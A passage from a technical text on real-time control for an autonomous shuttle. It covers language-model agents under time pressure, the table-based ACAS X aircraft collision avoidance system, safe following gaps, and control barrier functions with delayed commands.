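In training, the simulator paused during each search and then played out the frames that would have passed in that time. To run the agents in real time, the researchers put the game and the reflex policy on one graphics processor and the search on another. They tested Tetris, Pac-Man and Snake on three types of Nvidia processor at 8 to 12 frames per second. At 9 frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation without retraining.

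The share of late searches depended on the hardware. In Tetris, the fastest processor, the H100, missed 0.014% of its deadlines at every speed. The slower A40 missed 0.046% at 8 frames per second and 51% at 12. In Pac-Man at 12 frames per second, the H100 missed 4% and the A100 missed 30%.

Muppidi and colleagues attribute the Pac-Man misses to unusually slow searches because 95% of searches finished with time to spare, but the slowest 5% cannot account for a 30% miss rate. The researchers measured the spare time against the four-frame deadline, so many of the misses may have come from shorter searches, which leave less time for delays.

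A similar shuttle would rely heavily on its reflex policy. During a four-frame search at 10 m/s, with frames of 100 ms, the reflex policy would control the first 3 m of travel, so it has to be safe by itself. The search also needs an exact simulator to predict where the reflex moves will lead. Games provide one, but traffic is too unpredictable to simulate exactly. Muppidi and colleagues chose the possible search times by hand and found that results depended substantially on which planner they started from.

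### Language models that plan and react

A reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, is a poor anytime algorithm because it usually has no answer until the end. When Wen and colleagues cut off such a model at its token limit, it usually produced no move and scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model that answered with little reasoning. (A *token* is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

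Their alternative, AgileThinker, runs two language models in parallel. The *planning thread* reasons at length about the state the game was in when that reasoning began. Near the end of each time step, the *reactive thread* reads the latest state of the game and the unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move. AgileThinker can therefore use a half-finished plan, which a planner working alone cannot.

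In one game of Snake, a reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. A planning agent recognised the trap but was still reasoning about a position two moves old. AgileThinker's reactive thread used the plan's warning and headed for safer food.

AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder, while the reactive agent's fell to 0.15. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as the pace rose, while the planning agent's fell to 0.05. Some of AgileThinker's advantage may come from extra computing, because it runs two models at once.

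Designers have to decide how much of each step to give the reactive thread. If it gets too little time, it cannot use the plan, and if it gets too much, it starts before the planning thread has got far and then sits idle after choosing a move. For steps of 8,000 tokens, the best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in a road-crossing game and about 2,000 in Snake and a cooking game. AgileThinker beat the single-model agents over a wide range of allowances, so a rough estimate of the best one may be enough.

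Most of these tests measured time in tokens, but Wen and colleagues also ran the games against a real clock, with the following scores.

| Game | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road crossing | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

This test shows that the advantage does not depend on counting tokens. But each time step lasted six minutes, in which the shuttle could drive 3.6 km, so the test does not show that the system is fast enough to control a vehicle.

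### Training a model against the clock

AgileThinker gives the reactive thread the same share of every step, whether the situation is urgent or not. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single model to choose for itself when to act. They combined three techniques:

- **Real-time practice.** The game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, so the model experiences the results of thinking too long.
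- **New observations during reasoning.** The program adds each new state of the game to the model's text as it appears, so the model can change its mind partway through.
- **Gradually increasing pressure.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens per time step and shrinks the interval in stages. To reach 50 tokens, it shrinks by about 20% at each stage.

They then compared how much reward each method lost when the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, on the kinds of task used in training and on a new task in each game.

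| Method | Loss on trained tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time training, all three techniques | 18% | 31% |
| Budget forcing (cut off the reasoning and demand a move) | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Training in a world that waits | At least 97% | At least 97% |

The percentages do not show each method's starting score. A model that never reasoned lost almost nothing, but it scored poorly at every speed. The comparison also puts AgileThinker at a disadvantage, which used a small model trained in an environment that waits for the agent to act. In its original tests, AgileThinker had at least 4,000 tokens per step, 80 times the shortest interval here.

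The methods also failed in different ways. In the new Frogger task, the player has to cross a busy road and return. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained in an environment that waits for each move lost every game because something hit the player before the model acted. Budget forcing always produced a move in time, but 76% of its games ended because of a bad move. The model with real-time training won 69% of its games, lost 19% because it acted too late, and lost 12% because it made a bad move.

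Schneider and colleagues added the techniques one at a time in Snake to find out what each contributed. The table gives the average reward on trained tasks, out of 1.

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| World that waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Add real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Add new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Add gradually increasing pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

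Real-time practice helped at every speed. New observations helped greatly at 200 tokens but little at the faster speeds, perhaps because the model had too few tokens to use them. Gradually increasing the pressure helped substantially at 100 and 50 tokens, though on the new task at 50 tokens it raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.60. The researchers always added the techniques in the same order, so the results do not show how well any of the later ones would work alone.

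The model was small, with four billion parameters, and the games were simple. Training also seems to have ended at the same speed as each test, so the results are little evidence of how a model would perform at a speed it was not trained on. Gradually increasing the time pressure requires control over how fast the environment changes, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real street.

Counting time in tokens makes the results independent of any particular computer, but it doesn't show how slow the models might be on a road. Wen and colleagues measured 0.047 seconds per token for a much larger model. At that speed, 50 tokens take 2.4 seconds, during which the shuttle would travel 24 m, almost twice its braking distance. To produce 50 tokens within one 100 ms time step, a model would have to generate 500 tokens a second, and that leaves no time to process the camera images.

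## Computing decisions in advance: aircraft collision avoidance

If an agent can face only a limited number of situations, its designers can work out the best action for each one beforehand and store the answers in a table, so the agent does not have to compute them as it acts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took this approach with the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is mandatory on large airliners worldwide.

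### Warning early, but not too often

Both systems back up air traffic control. They track nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, issue a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. Engineers measure safety by counting *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft pass within 100 ft (30 m) vertically and 500 ft (150 m) horizontally.

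An early warning gives pilots more time, but most aircraft that look threatening half a minute ahead would have missed anyway. An FAA contractor told the Flight Safety Foundation (2014) that a system could in theory prevent every collision by alerting all the time. Pilots would soon stop trusting it, and each needless climb could bring them closer to a third aircraft. TCAS already has this problem. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that more than 80% of its alerts occur during normal operations. About half come from aircraft deliberately flying 500 ft apart.

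TCAS extends each aircraft's path in a straight line, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives the most separation. Engineers added many hand-written rules for cases that don't fit these assumptions. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb, while the other crew was also descending, following its TCAS instruction. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), reversing the second crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

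Engineers later fixed this case, but changing the rules was slow. Version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. By 2010, nobody could say why some of the rules were there, according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010). The paper proposed that engineers write down penalties for unwanted outcomes and a model of how aircraft behave, and let a computer derive the decisions.

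### What an alert costs

ACAS X minimises expected cost, which is the same as maximising expected return with the signs reversed. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, published these costs for a 2011 research prototype:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory (climb or descend at 1,500 ft per minute) | 0.01 |
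| Stronger advisory (2,500 ft per minute) | 0.009 |
| Reversal from climb to descend, or the other way round | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.000001 |

The penalty for an advisory is a hundredth of the penalty for a near collision, so an advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. A tiny reward for each second without an advisory favors ending an advisory once the danger has passed. The reward is so small that it would take 10,000 of those seconds to offset the penalty for one advisory, and an encounter lasts less than a minute.

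These numbers set the balance between safety and needless alerts; they don't measure the harm of a collision. The developers changed them repeatedly in later versions. There is no discount factor, so a collision 30 seconds ahead counts as much as one five seconds ahead.

### Modelling the aircraft and the pilot

The prototype describes an encounter with seven variables. Four concern vertical movement: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, and a variable that records which advisory is active and whether the pilot is following it. The other three are the horizontal distance, the relative horizontal speed and its direction. Every second, both aircraft receive small random accelerations, except that an aircraft following an advisory accelerates vertically as instructed.

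The pilot is the slowest part of the system. In the model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a 1/6 chance of responding each second. The average delay is five seconds, but about 16% of pilots have still not responded after ten chances. When the advisory changes, the chance is 1/4 each second and the average delay is three seconds. In the more detailed of the model's two versions, the pilot keeps following the old advisory until responding to the new one. The state includes the command that has not yet taken effect, which is the same remedy for delay as in the earlier section on latency.

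Allowing for unpredictable pilots when computing the table roughly halved near collisions with them in simulation, and barely increased near collisions with predictable pilots. A table computed for pilots who always respond after exactly five seconds led to 5.8 near collisions per 100,000 simulated encounters with such pilots and 14.0 with unpredictable ones. A table computed for unpredictable pilots led to 5.9 with predictable pilots and 7.2 with unpredictable ones.

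### Filling the table backwards

The computer fills the table by *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works back in time. For each state s and action a, with k seconds left, it calculates

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and the last term is the cost of the best action a′ from s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. Because the table for k − 1 seconds is already complete, each step requires calculating only one second ahead.

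Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude. Each second, they have a 50% chance of moving apart permanently without an advisory and a 90% chance with one. This example uses invented figures and is far simpler than the real model.

| Seconds left | Cost of an advisory now | Cost of waiting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.110 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.500 | Advisory |
| 2 | 0.01 + 0.1² = 0.020 | 0.5 × 0.110 = 0.055 | Advisory |
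| 3 | 0.01 + 0.1³ = 0.011 | 0.5 × 0.020 = 0.010 | Wait |

With three seconds left, waiting is slightly better because the aircraft may well separate on their own and there is still time to act if they don't. The calculation produces this result without a rule about waiting. The real table has a similar feature that surprised experienced TCAS engineers. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the system sometimes delays the advisory until one is clearly above the other, to avoid giving an instruction it would soon have to reverse.

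A table covering every combination of the seven variables would have to include more than a trillion states, because the prototype has about 1.75 million vertical states and 730,000 horizontal ones. But advisories affect only vertical movement, so the computer can separately calculate how long the aircraft will take to come close horizontally and the penalty for each advisory at each possible time. During flight, the system averages those penalties, weighted by the probability of each time. Computing both sets of tables took less than 15 minutes.

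### One second of operation

The aircraft carries the finished table and repeats four steps every second:

1. Sensors measure the position and movement of nearby aircraft.
2. The system turns the measurements into a set of possible states, each with a probability.
3. It looks up the cost of every advisory in each of those states and averages them.
4. It issues the advisory with the lowest average cost, or none if silence is cheapest.

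The averaging matters when sensor data leave the other aircraft's position uncertain. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it is slightly above and a 30% chance that it is slightly below. Descending has a penalty of 0.02 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, so its average penalty is 0.104. If waiting has a penalty of 0.08 in both cases, the system waits. A system that used only the more likely position would descend. TCAS relies on single estimates of this kind.

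The system must also estimate whether the pilot is following the advisory. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speeds that would be likely if the pilot were complying and if the pilot were not, then updates the probability of each.

In one simulated encounter, after 19 seconds, the average penalty was 0.044 for "descend", 0.046 for silence and 0.055 for "climb". The prototype therefore issued "descend", and two seconds later it strengthened the advisory. The aircraft passed 441 ft apart vertically. TCAS also issued "descend", but six seconds after the prototype did, and the encounter ended in a near collision. The penalties for "descend" and silence differed by only 0.002, so a small increase in the penalty for alerting would have delayed the prototype's advisory.

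### Results against TCAS

The usual safety measure is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The first row below gives the share of all simulated encounters that ended in a near collision, and the other rows give risk ratios. The last row comes from *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015), a study in which both aircraft carried the system.

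| Version | Risk with TCAS | Risk with new system | Alerts compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 prototype | 0.021% of encounters | 0.007% of encounters | 73% fewer |
| 2013 version | 3.60% | 1.48% | 50% or 59% fewer |
| 2015 prototype | 0.80% | 0.28% | 18% fewer |

Holland and colleagues (2013) give both figures for alerts. In their safety test, there were about 1.5 near collisions with the system for every 100 without it. The system itself caused more than half of those by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely, and TCAS caused twice as many this way.

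The new system was safer in all three tests, but the reduction in alerts varied widely. This may be partly because the tests used different kinds of encounters. The 2013 count used more than 100,000 recorded encounters that, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, had triggered TCAS alerts. Such a collection includes many cases where a new system could avoid an alert that TCAS issued, but few where it might issue one that TCAS didn't. The 2015 figure came from randomly generated encounters.

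### Retuning the costs

The first version that the developers assessed for use by airline pilots issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, and 54% more advisories that sent one aircraft through the other's altitude. In one encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart.

The prototype's published penalties show how this can happen. Ten reversals at 0.01 each add up to 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for a near collision, and each one can look worthwhile when the system issues it. The formula did not account for confusion, but pilots who hear "climb" and "descend" alternately will probably do neither.

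Holland and colleagues describe how the developers corrected this over nine rounds in 15 months. In each round, they ran the new table on all the test encounters, and experts listed what was unacceptable and ranked it. The team then changed the costs that seemed responsible and computed a new table. Three of the changes were:

- **Reversals.** The team raised the cost of the first and made the cost of any further one infinite.
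- **Disruptive manoeuvres.** Early versions alerted less often than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often. A new term charged for the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised one, so the system issued "level off" more often instead.
- **Alerts in general.** The team raised the price of every alert.

Because the penalty is infinite, it works as a constraint. A computer filling in a table can rule the action out, whereas a learning agent may break its limits.

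By the ninth round, the new system had about two-thirds fewer reversals and 53% fewer altitude crossings than TCAS. It had to strengthen advisories 6% more often, although the team had required it to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Holland and colleagues explain that the new system starts with the gentlest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a forceful one and weakens it later.

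### Sound practice or fitting to the test?

This is the trial-and-error reward design that Knox and colleagues warned about. The developers also reported the final results on the same recorded encounters they had used to make the adjustments, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new encounters.

The danger is smaller than it would be for a neural network trained on those encounters. The team could change only a modest number of costs, too few to fit 100,000 cases individually. The computer derived the table from the model of aircraft and pilots, so a change that suppressed a bad reversal in one encounter also applied to every similar one. The team also measured success separately from the costs. It still counted near collisions, so lowering the cost of a collision could not make the system look safer. Risk estimates came from millions of encounters generated from nine months of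 US radar data, with a European model as a further check.

Dynamic programming also makes faults easier to trace. A reinforcement learning agent may behave badly because its reward is wrong or because it has not learned well. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for the model, apart from approximations such as the spacing of the grid, so bad behaviour usually comes from a fault in the costs or the model.

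More tuning cannot reveal situations that are missing from both the model and the tests. In 2012, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, because the developers had not modelled such approaches. They later built a separate table for these approaches.

Lee and colleagues instead used a program that chose the random events in a simulated encounter, such as when a pilot turned or climbed, and searched for the most likely sequence that ended in a near collision. It found such a sequence in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters it searched and 25% of those with three aircraft. The program was searching specifically for failures, and most of the sequences were extremely improbable, so these percentages are not failure rates. In a typical case, the two aircraft crossed altitudes during a pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began to climb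 from below the intruder.

In some more worrying three-aircraft failures, all three aircraft received the same advised climb rate and never separated vertically. This happened because aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend, so each of the three can receive conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this fault, which also concerned the TCAS team. Tests with two aircraft could not have revealed it, however carefully anyone tuned the costs.

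### Replacing the table with a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its table for turns has 120 million states and five actions, and takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers reduced it by a factor of 180. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. The network has about 600,000 parameters and needs only a few megabytes.

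Even a small error in the scores can change the advisory. If the two best actions score 0.50 and 0.51, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order. When trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network chose the same action as the table in only 72% to 74% of the states where the table advised a turn. The researchers then increased the penalty for errors that made the best action look worse or another look better, and agreement rose to between 90% and 94%. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network performed slightly better than the table on the measures they tested, perhaps because it smoothed out the jumps between grid points.

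Simulation cannot check every state, and a network is even harder to inspect than a table. Julian and colleagues acknowledge significant concerns about certification. Formal verification provides stronger evidence by proving mathematically that a system always has some property. Lee and colleagues cite two such analyses of ACAS X, one of which used a simplified version of the system. They note that such methods generally require approximations because the full system has too many internal variables.

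A proof about the table would not automatically apply to the network, because the two disagree in up to a tenth of the states where the table advises a turn. Even a proof about the network itself, for example that it always advises a turn when an intruder is close and straight ahead, would not show that the sensors had located the intruder correctly or that this was the right property to prove.

### From standard to cockpit

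The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, took effect in February 2020. In March 2022, the agency stopped accepting applications to approve new TCAS designs. Undated FAA slides written after that still list no certifications of the new system. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) proposed rules for introducing it in Europe, and FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reported in early 2026 that US and European regulators had acted to permit its use. TCAS remains the system with a proven record in service.

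A collision in January 2025 showed the limits of improving the objective. An airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but it gives no climb or descend instructions close to the ground. ACAS Xa has a similar cut-off, which overrides the table. An FAA manager told investigators that either system would have given only a general traffic alert. In a simulation, a prototype system for helicopters would have alerted the army crew 73 seconds before the collision.

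The US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* (2026) has a section on the altitude below which ACAS Xa gives no alerts. In November 2026, negotiators from both chambers of Congress agreed to require many aircraft to carry receivers for the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Congress still has to approve the agreement, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026).

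### Why a street is harder

A table works for ACAS X because an encounter usually involves two aircraft, a few variables and a handful of possible instructions. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in a 2010 report that memory and computing time grow exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose a table for the shuttle used ten values for each variable, with two variables for the shuttle and four for every other road user. It would have a million states with one other road user and 10²² with five. At one byte per state, the larger table would take up ten billion terabytes.

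The shortcut that spared the prototype from handling a trillion states would not help the shuttle much. The computer can treat an aircraft's altitude and horizontal path separately because advisories change only the altitude. When the shuttle brakes or steers, it changes its distance from everyone nearby, and they react to it. Aircraft also report their altitude by radio, but the shuttle would get no such report from a child behind a van.

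ACAS X also has much less to do than the shuttle. Pilots and controllers get the aircraft to its destination, and the system can stay silent for almost the whole flight. The shuttle has to keep choosing actions, and it has to make progress as well as avoid collisions. A table could still handle a small part of the shuttle's job, such as deciding when to brake for the vehicle in front. That decision depends on the gap and the two speeds, so with 100 values for each, the table would have only a million entries.

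## Calculating safety margins

A safety margin is distance, time or capacity held in reserve against error and delay. The shuttle's margins must be large enough to prevent collisions but small enough that it doesn't block the road. A few formulas give the minimum margins, but they all rely on assumptions about brakes, computers and the behavior of other people.

### Stopping distance

At speed v, the shuttle travels vτ metres during its latency τ, before the brakes act. Braking at a constant rate b then takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b) metres:

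stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2b)

Braking from 10 m/s takes 12.5 m. A latency of 0.1 seconds adds 1 m, for a total of 13.5 m, and a latency of one second adds 10 m, for a total of 22.5 m.

The formula also works backwards. If the road is visibly clear for d metres, the highest speed from which the shuttle can stop in that distance is

v = √(b²τ² + 2bd) − bτ

The table applies both formulas to the shuttle. The last column gives the time for the 5 km route if the view is never longer than 15 m and the shuttle keeps to its 10 m/s limit.

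| Latency | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Safe speed with 15 m of clear view | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 13.5 m | 10.6 m/s | 500 s |
| 0.2 s | 14.5 m | 10.2 m/s | 500 s |
| 0.5 s | 17.5 m | 9.1 m/s | 547 s |
| 1 s | 22.5 m | 7.7 m/s | 653 s |

Increasing the model's computing time from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds doesn't lengthen the trip, because the speed limit already restricts the shuttle's speed. A model that takes one second makes the trip two and a half minutes longer, so its decisions have to be good enough to justify the delay. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for robots that work near people. A model's computing time adds to the safety distance, so designers have to weigh it against floor space, braking power and sensor coverage.

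Both τ and b should be set close to the worst values the shuttle will meet. A wet road that halves its braking to 2 m/s² doubles the braking distance to 25 m. Averages are a poor guide to latency, as *LACART* (2026) acknowledges about its own robot car. The car's position data were 62 ms old on average, but some were older. A delay of 62 ms corresponds to 6 cm of travel at 1 m/s and 62 cm at the shuttle's top speed.

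One way to find a realistic maximum delay is to list every stage and record where each figure came from. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) does this for an emergency stop, marking each delay as measured, configured by the engineers or taken from a data sheet. The light sensor takes 11 ms, and the figures for the wireless safety message are between 30 ms and 192 ms. The engineers kept the robot within range of a single wireless access point, which allowed a shorter timeout and a smaller distance between the robot and people.

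The shuttle's sensors also need enough range. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) shows that a simple vehicle needs to detect obstacles at roughly its braking distance or beyond. Otherwise, it can detect an obstacle too late to avoid it.

### Following another vehicle

The shuttle must leave its full stopping distance in front of a stationary obstacle, but it can follow a moving car more closely because that car also needs some distance to stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, 2017) gives a formula for the minimum gap, as part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper uses a formula because test driving cannot supply the evidence that a car is safe. To show that a car causes no more than one fatal accident per billion hours, engineers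 would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to its planning software.

Let the rear vehicle travel at vᵣ and the front one at v_f. The minimum safe gap is

gap = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front vehicle might brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's.

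Suppose the shuttle and a car ahead both travel at 10 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 1 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The shuttle then needs a gap of 12.7 m. The table shows the gap it would need if one of the assumptions were wrong.

| What goes wrong | Gap needed | Who or what can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.7 m | |
| The shuttle takes 1 s to respond | 19.4 m | Its computer |
| It accelerates at 2 m/s² before responding | 14.1 m | Its driving policy |
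| It brakes at only 3 m/s² | 17.3 m | Worn brakes or a wet road |
| The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 13.9 m | The other driver |
| The car ahead hits a lorry and stops dead | 18.9 m | The other driver |

The shuttle's operator can test its computer and brakes, but cannot control the car in front or know how good its brakes are. The formula also assumes that the car ahead never reverses. Setting B to infinity would cover even a car that stops instantly, but the shuttle would treat every moving car as parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow this way, and propose that regulators choose reasonable values.

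When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the rear vehicle to brake at b or harder, after its response time, until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. Each dangerous period begins at a safe gap, and the required braking ends it without a collision, either at another safe gap or with the vehicle stationary. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the rule with a computer theorem prover and extended the result to working code. The proof covers movement along the lane and depends on the same assumptions.

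A driver who cuts in 5 m ahead of the shuttle can leave a dangerously small gap that the shuttle had no chance to prevent. Under RSS, the driver is at fault for cutting in recklessly. The RSS paper acknowledges that no rule can guarantee a car will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one swerves into it. RSS is instead meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Assigning fault this way is useful in court, but passengers can be hurt just as badly when another driver is to blame.

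Oncoming traffic requires even more trust in the other driver. If the shuttle and a car approach each other at 10 m/s, and the car has the same response time, acceleration and brakes as the shuttle, the safe distance is 37.8 m, assuming the other driver also brakes.

When several vehicles are ahead, the shuttle can calculate how hard it must brake for each one and apply the strongest braking. This works because braking harder for one vehicle also helps it avoid the others. Handling each hazard separately can fail when the shuttle has to steer, because moving right to avoid a cyclist on the left could make it hit a van on the right.

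### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* turns a safety margin into a test that a computer can apply to any proposed action. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it is not. For the shuttle and a stationary obstacle, ignoring latency for now, h can be the room left over after braking:

h = gap − v²/(2b)

At every time step, the action must satisfy

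h(next) ≥ (1 − λ)h(now)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier in the section on limits. With λ = 0.1, h can lose at most a tenth of its value per step. It can fall from 10 to 9 and then to 8.1, and after 20 steps it is still at least 1.2. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, give the short proof. After k steps, h is at least (1 − λ)ᵏ times its starting value, so if it starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. A small λ makes the shuttle slow down early, and a large one lets it approach the limit quickly.

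A safety filter uses this condition to correct the agent. If the agent proposes an acceleration u₀, the filter picks the u that

minimises (u − u₀)² subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − λ)h(now)

Suppose a lorry has broken down 20 m ahead and the agent proposes to hold its speed of 10 m/s. Here h = 20 − 12.5 = 7.5, so its next value must be at least 6.75. Holding speed for 0.1 seconds would reduce h to 6.5. The filter therefore replaces the command with braking at about 1 m/s², which just meets the condition. If the agent had proposed braking at 2 m/s², the filter would have left the command unchanged.

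The filter can always find a permitted action here because full braking shortens the gap and the braking distance by the same amount, which keeps h at 7.5. This depends on the choice of h. If the designer had based h on the gap alone, the filter would let the shuttle hold 10 m/s until it was 10 m from the lorry, too close to stop in time.

Two limits can also conflict. If the operator caps braking at 2 m/s² to protect standing passengers, but h was calculated for braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle can reach a state in which no action satisfies both limits. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for checking whether a pair of limits is always compatible.

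### Why delay defeats a simple filter

Now suppose each command takes 0.5 seconds, or five steps, to reach the brakes. The shuttle again approaches the lorry at 10 m/s, and the filter first commands braking when h falls below 10, at a distance of 22.5 m. By the time that command takes effect, the shuttle has moved about 5 m closer. Each later command is also too weak when it takes effect, because the filter calculated it for a larger gap. When h becomes negative, the filter commands full braking, but the weaker commands it has already sent take effect first. The shuttle needs about 0.6 m more than it has to stop, and it hits the lorry at about 2 m/s, even though every command met the condition when the filter calculated it, until no command could meet it.

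Kiss and colleagues found the same failure in a cruise control simulation. An automated car travelling at 20 m/s approached a car moving at 14 m/s, and its commands took effect after 1.2 seconds. The simple filter broke both the distance and acceleration limits because it reacted late and then had to react too strongly.

Smoothing noisy sensor readings can cause a similar delay. Engineers often do this so that noise does not make the brakes jerk, but it mixes old readings with new ones. If the shuttle averages its last second of distance readings while approaching the lorry at 10 m/s, the average lags by about half a second and overstates the gap by 5 m. *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, 2026) proves that a system can cross its safety boundary while the smoothed signal still shows it as safe. Malik proposes a filter that limits the size of this error, so designers can allow for it, but he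 has tested the filter only in simulation.

### Prediction and extra margin

The first remedy is prediction, as in the section on delay. The filter uses the five commands in transit to predict where the shuttle will be when the next command takes effect, and tests that command for that position. It then sends the brake command 27.5 m from the lorry instead of 22.5 m, so the brakes act at 22.5 m, as they would without delay. In the cruise control simulation, prediction kept the car within both limits.

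Prediction works only if the filter uses the correct delay. When Kiss and colleagues configured the filter for a delay of 0.6 seconds instead of the actual 1.2, the car broke the distance limit again. They fixed this by adding a margin that is large near the safety boundary and shrinks farther away, so the filter hardly interferes when there is plenty of room. Prediction also cannot prevent a collision caused by commands that were already in transit when the filter started, because no filter can recall them.

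Paredes Salazar and colleagues designed a filter for delays of unknown length. It predicts several steps ahead, assuming the command stays the same, and checks h at the last step. In a simulation with a one-step delay, the system broke its limits when the filter predicted one step ahead but stayed within them when it predicted three. Designers still need a rough upper bound on the delay to choose how far ahead to predict. The method also assumes a linear system, in which the effects of commands add up.

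The filter's own calculation takes time too. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, study a filter that takes up to T seconds to calculate a command while the previous one stays in force. The new command has to be safe when it starts, T seconds later, and remain safe while the filter calculates the next one. The reserve therefore has to last for 2T seconds, so the amount needed grows in proportion to T. If the reserve can shrink by 2 units per second, a filter that takes 0.1 seconds needs at least 0.4 units and one that takes 0.3 seconds needs 1.2. If the vehicle's controls can guarantee only 1 unit in the worst situation, no choice of margin will make the slower filter safe, and the designers have to speed up the calculation or restrict what the vehicle does.

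Designers can reduce the delay by putting the filter close to the brakes. *Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) compares a filter on the robot with safety limits inside a planner that runs on a distant computer. The planner has to predict the robot's current state from old measurements, and each predicted step can add another error from bumps or gusts of wind. By the paper's formula, with λ = 0.1, errors that neither grow nor fade, and a delay of five steps, the largest disturbance that the planner is guaranteed to tolerate is less than a tenth of the local filter's, even if the delay is known exactly. But the local filter looks only one step ahead, so it may react late or get stuck in front of an obstacle. Beger and colleagues propose using both, with the planner leaving some steering and braking in reserve for the filter.

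A margin based on the longest possible delay is larger than necessary when the delay is usually short. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) presents a method that estimates the delay during operation and allows for error in the estimate. If the shuttle's delay could be up to 0.5 seconds, it needs a margin of 5 m at full speed. If the estimate narrows the present delay to between 0.15 and 0.25 seconds, 2.5 m is enough.

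### Setting a margin from measured errors

Designers can use physics to calculate the shuttle's braking distance, but not how far a pedestrian will stray from a predicted path. They can instead measure past prediction errors and use *conformal prediction* to turn them into a margin, without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution.

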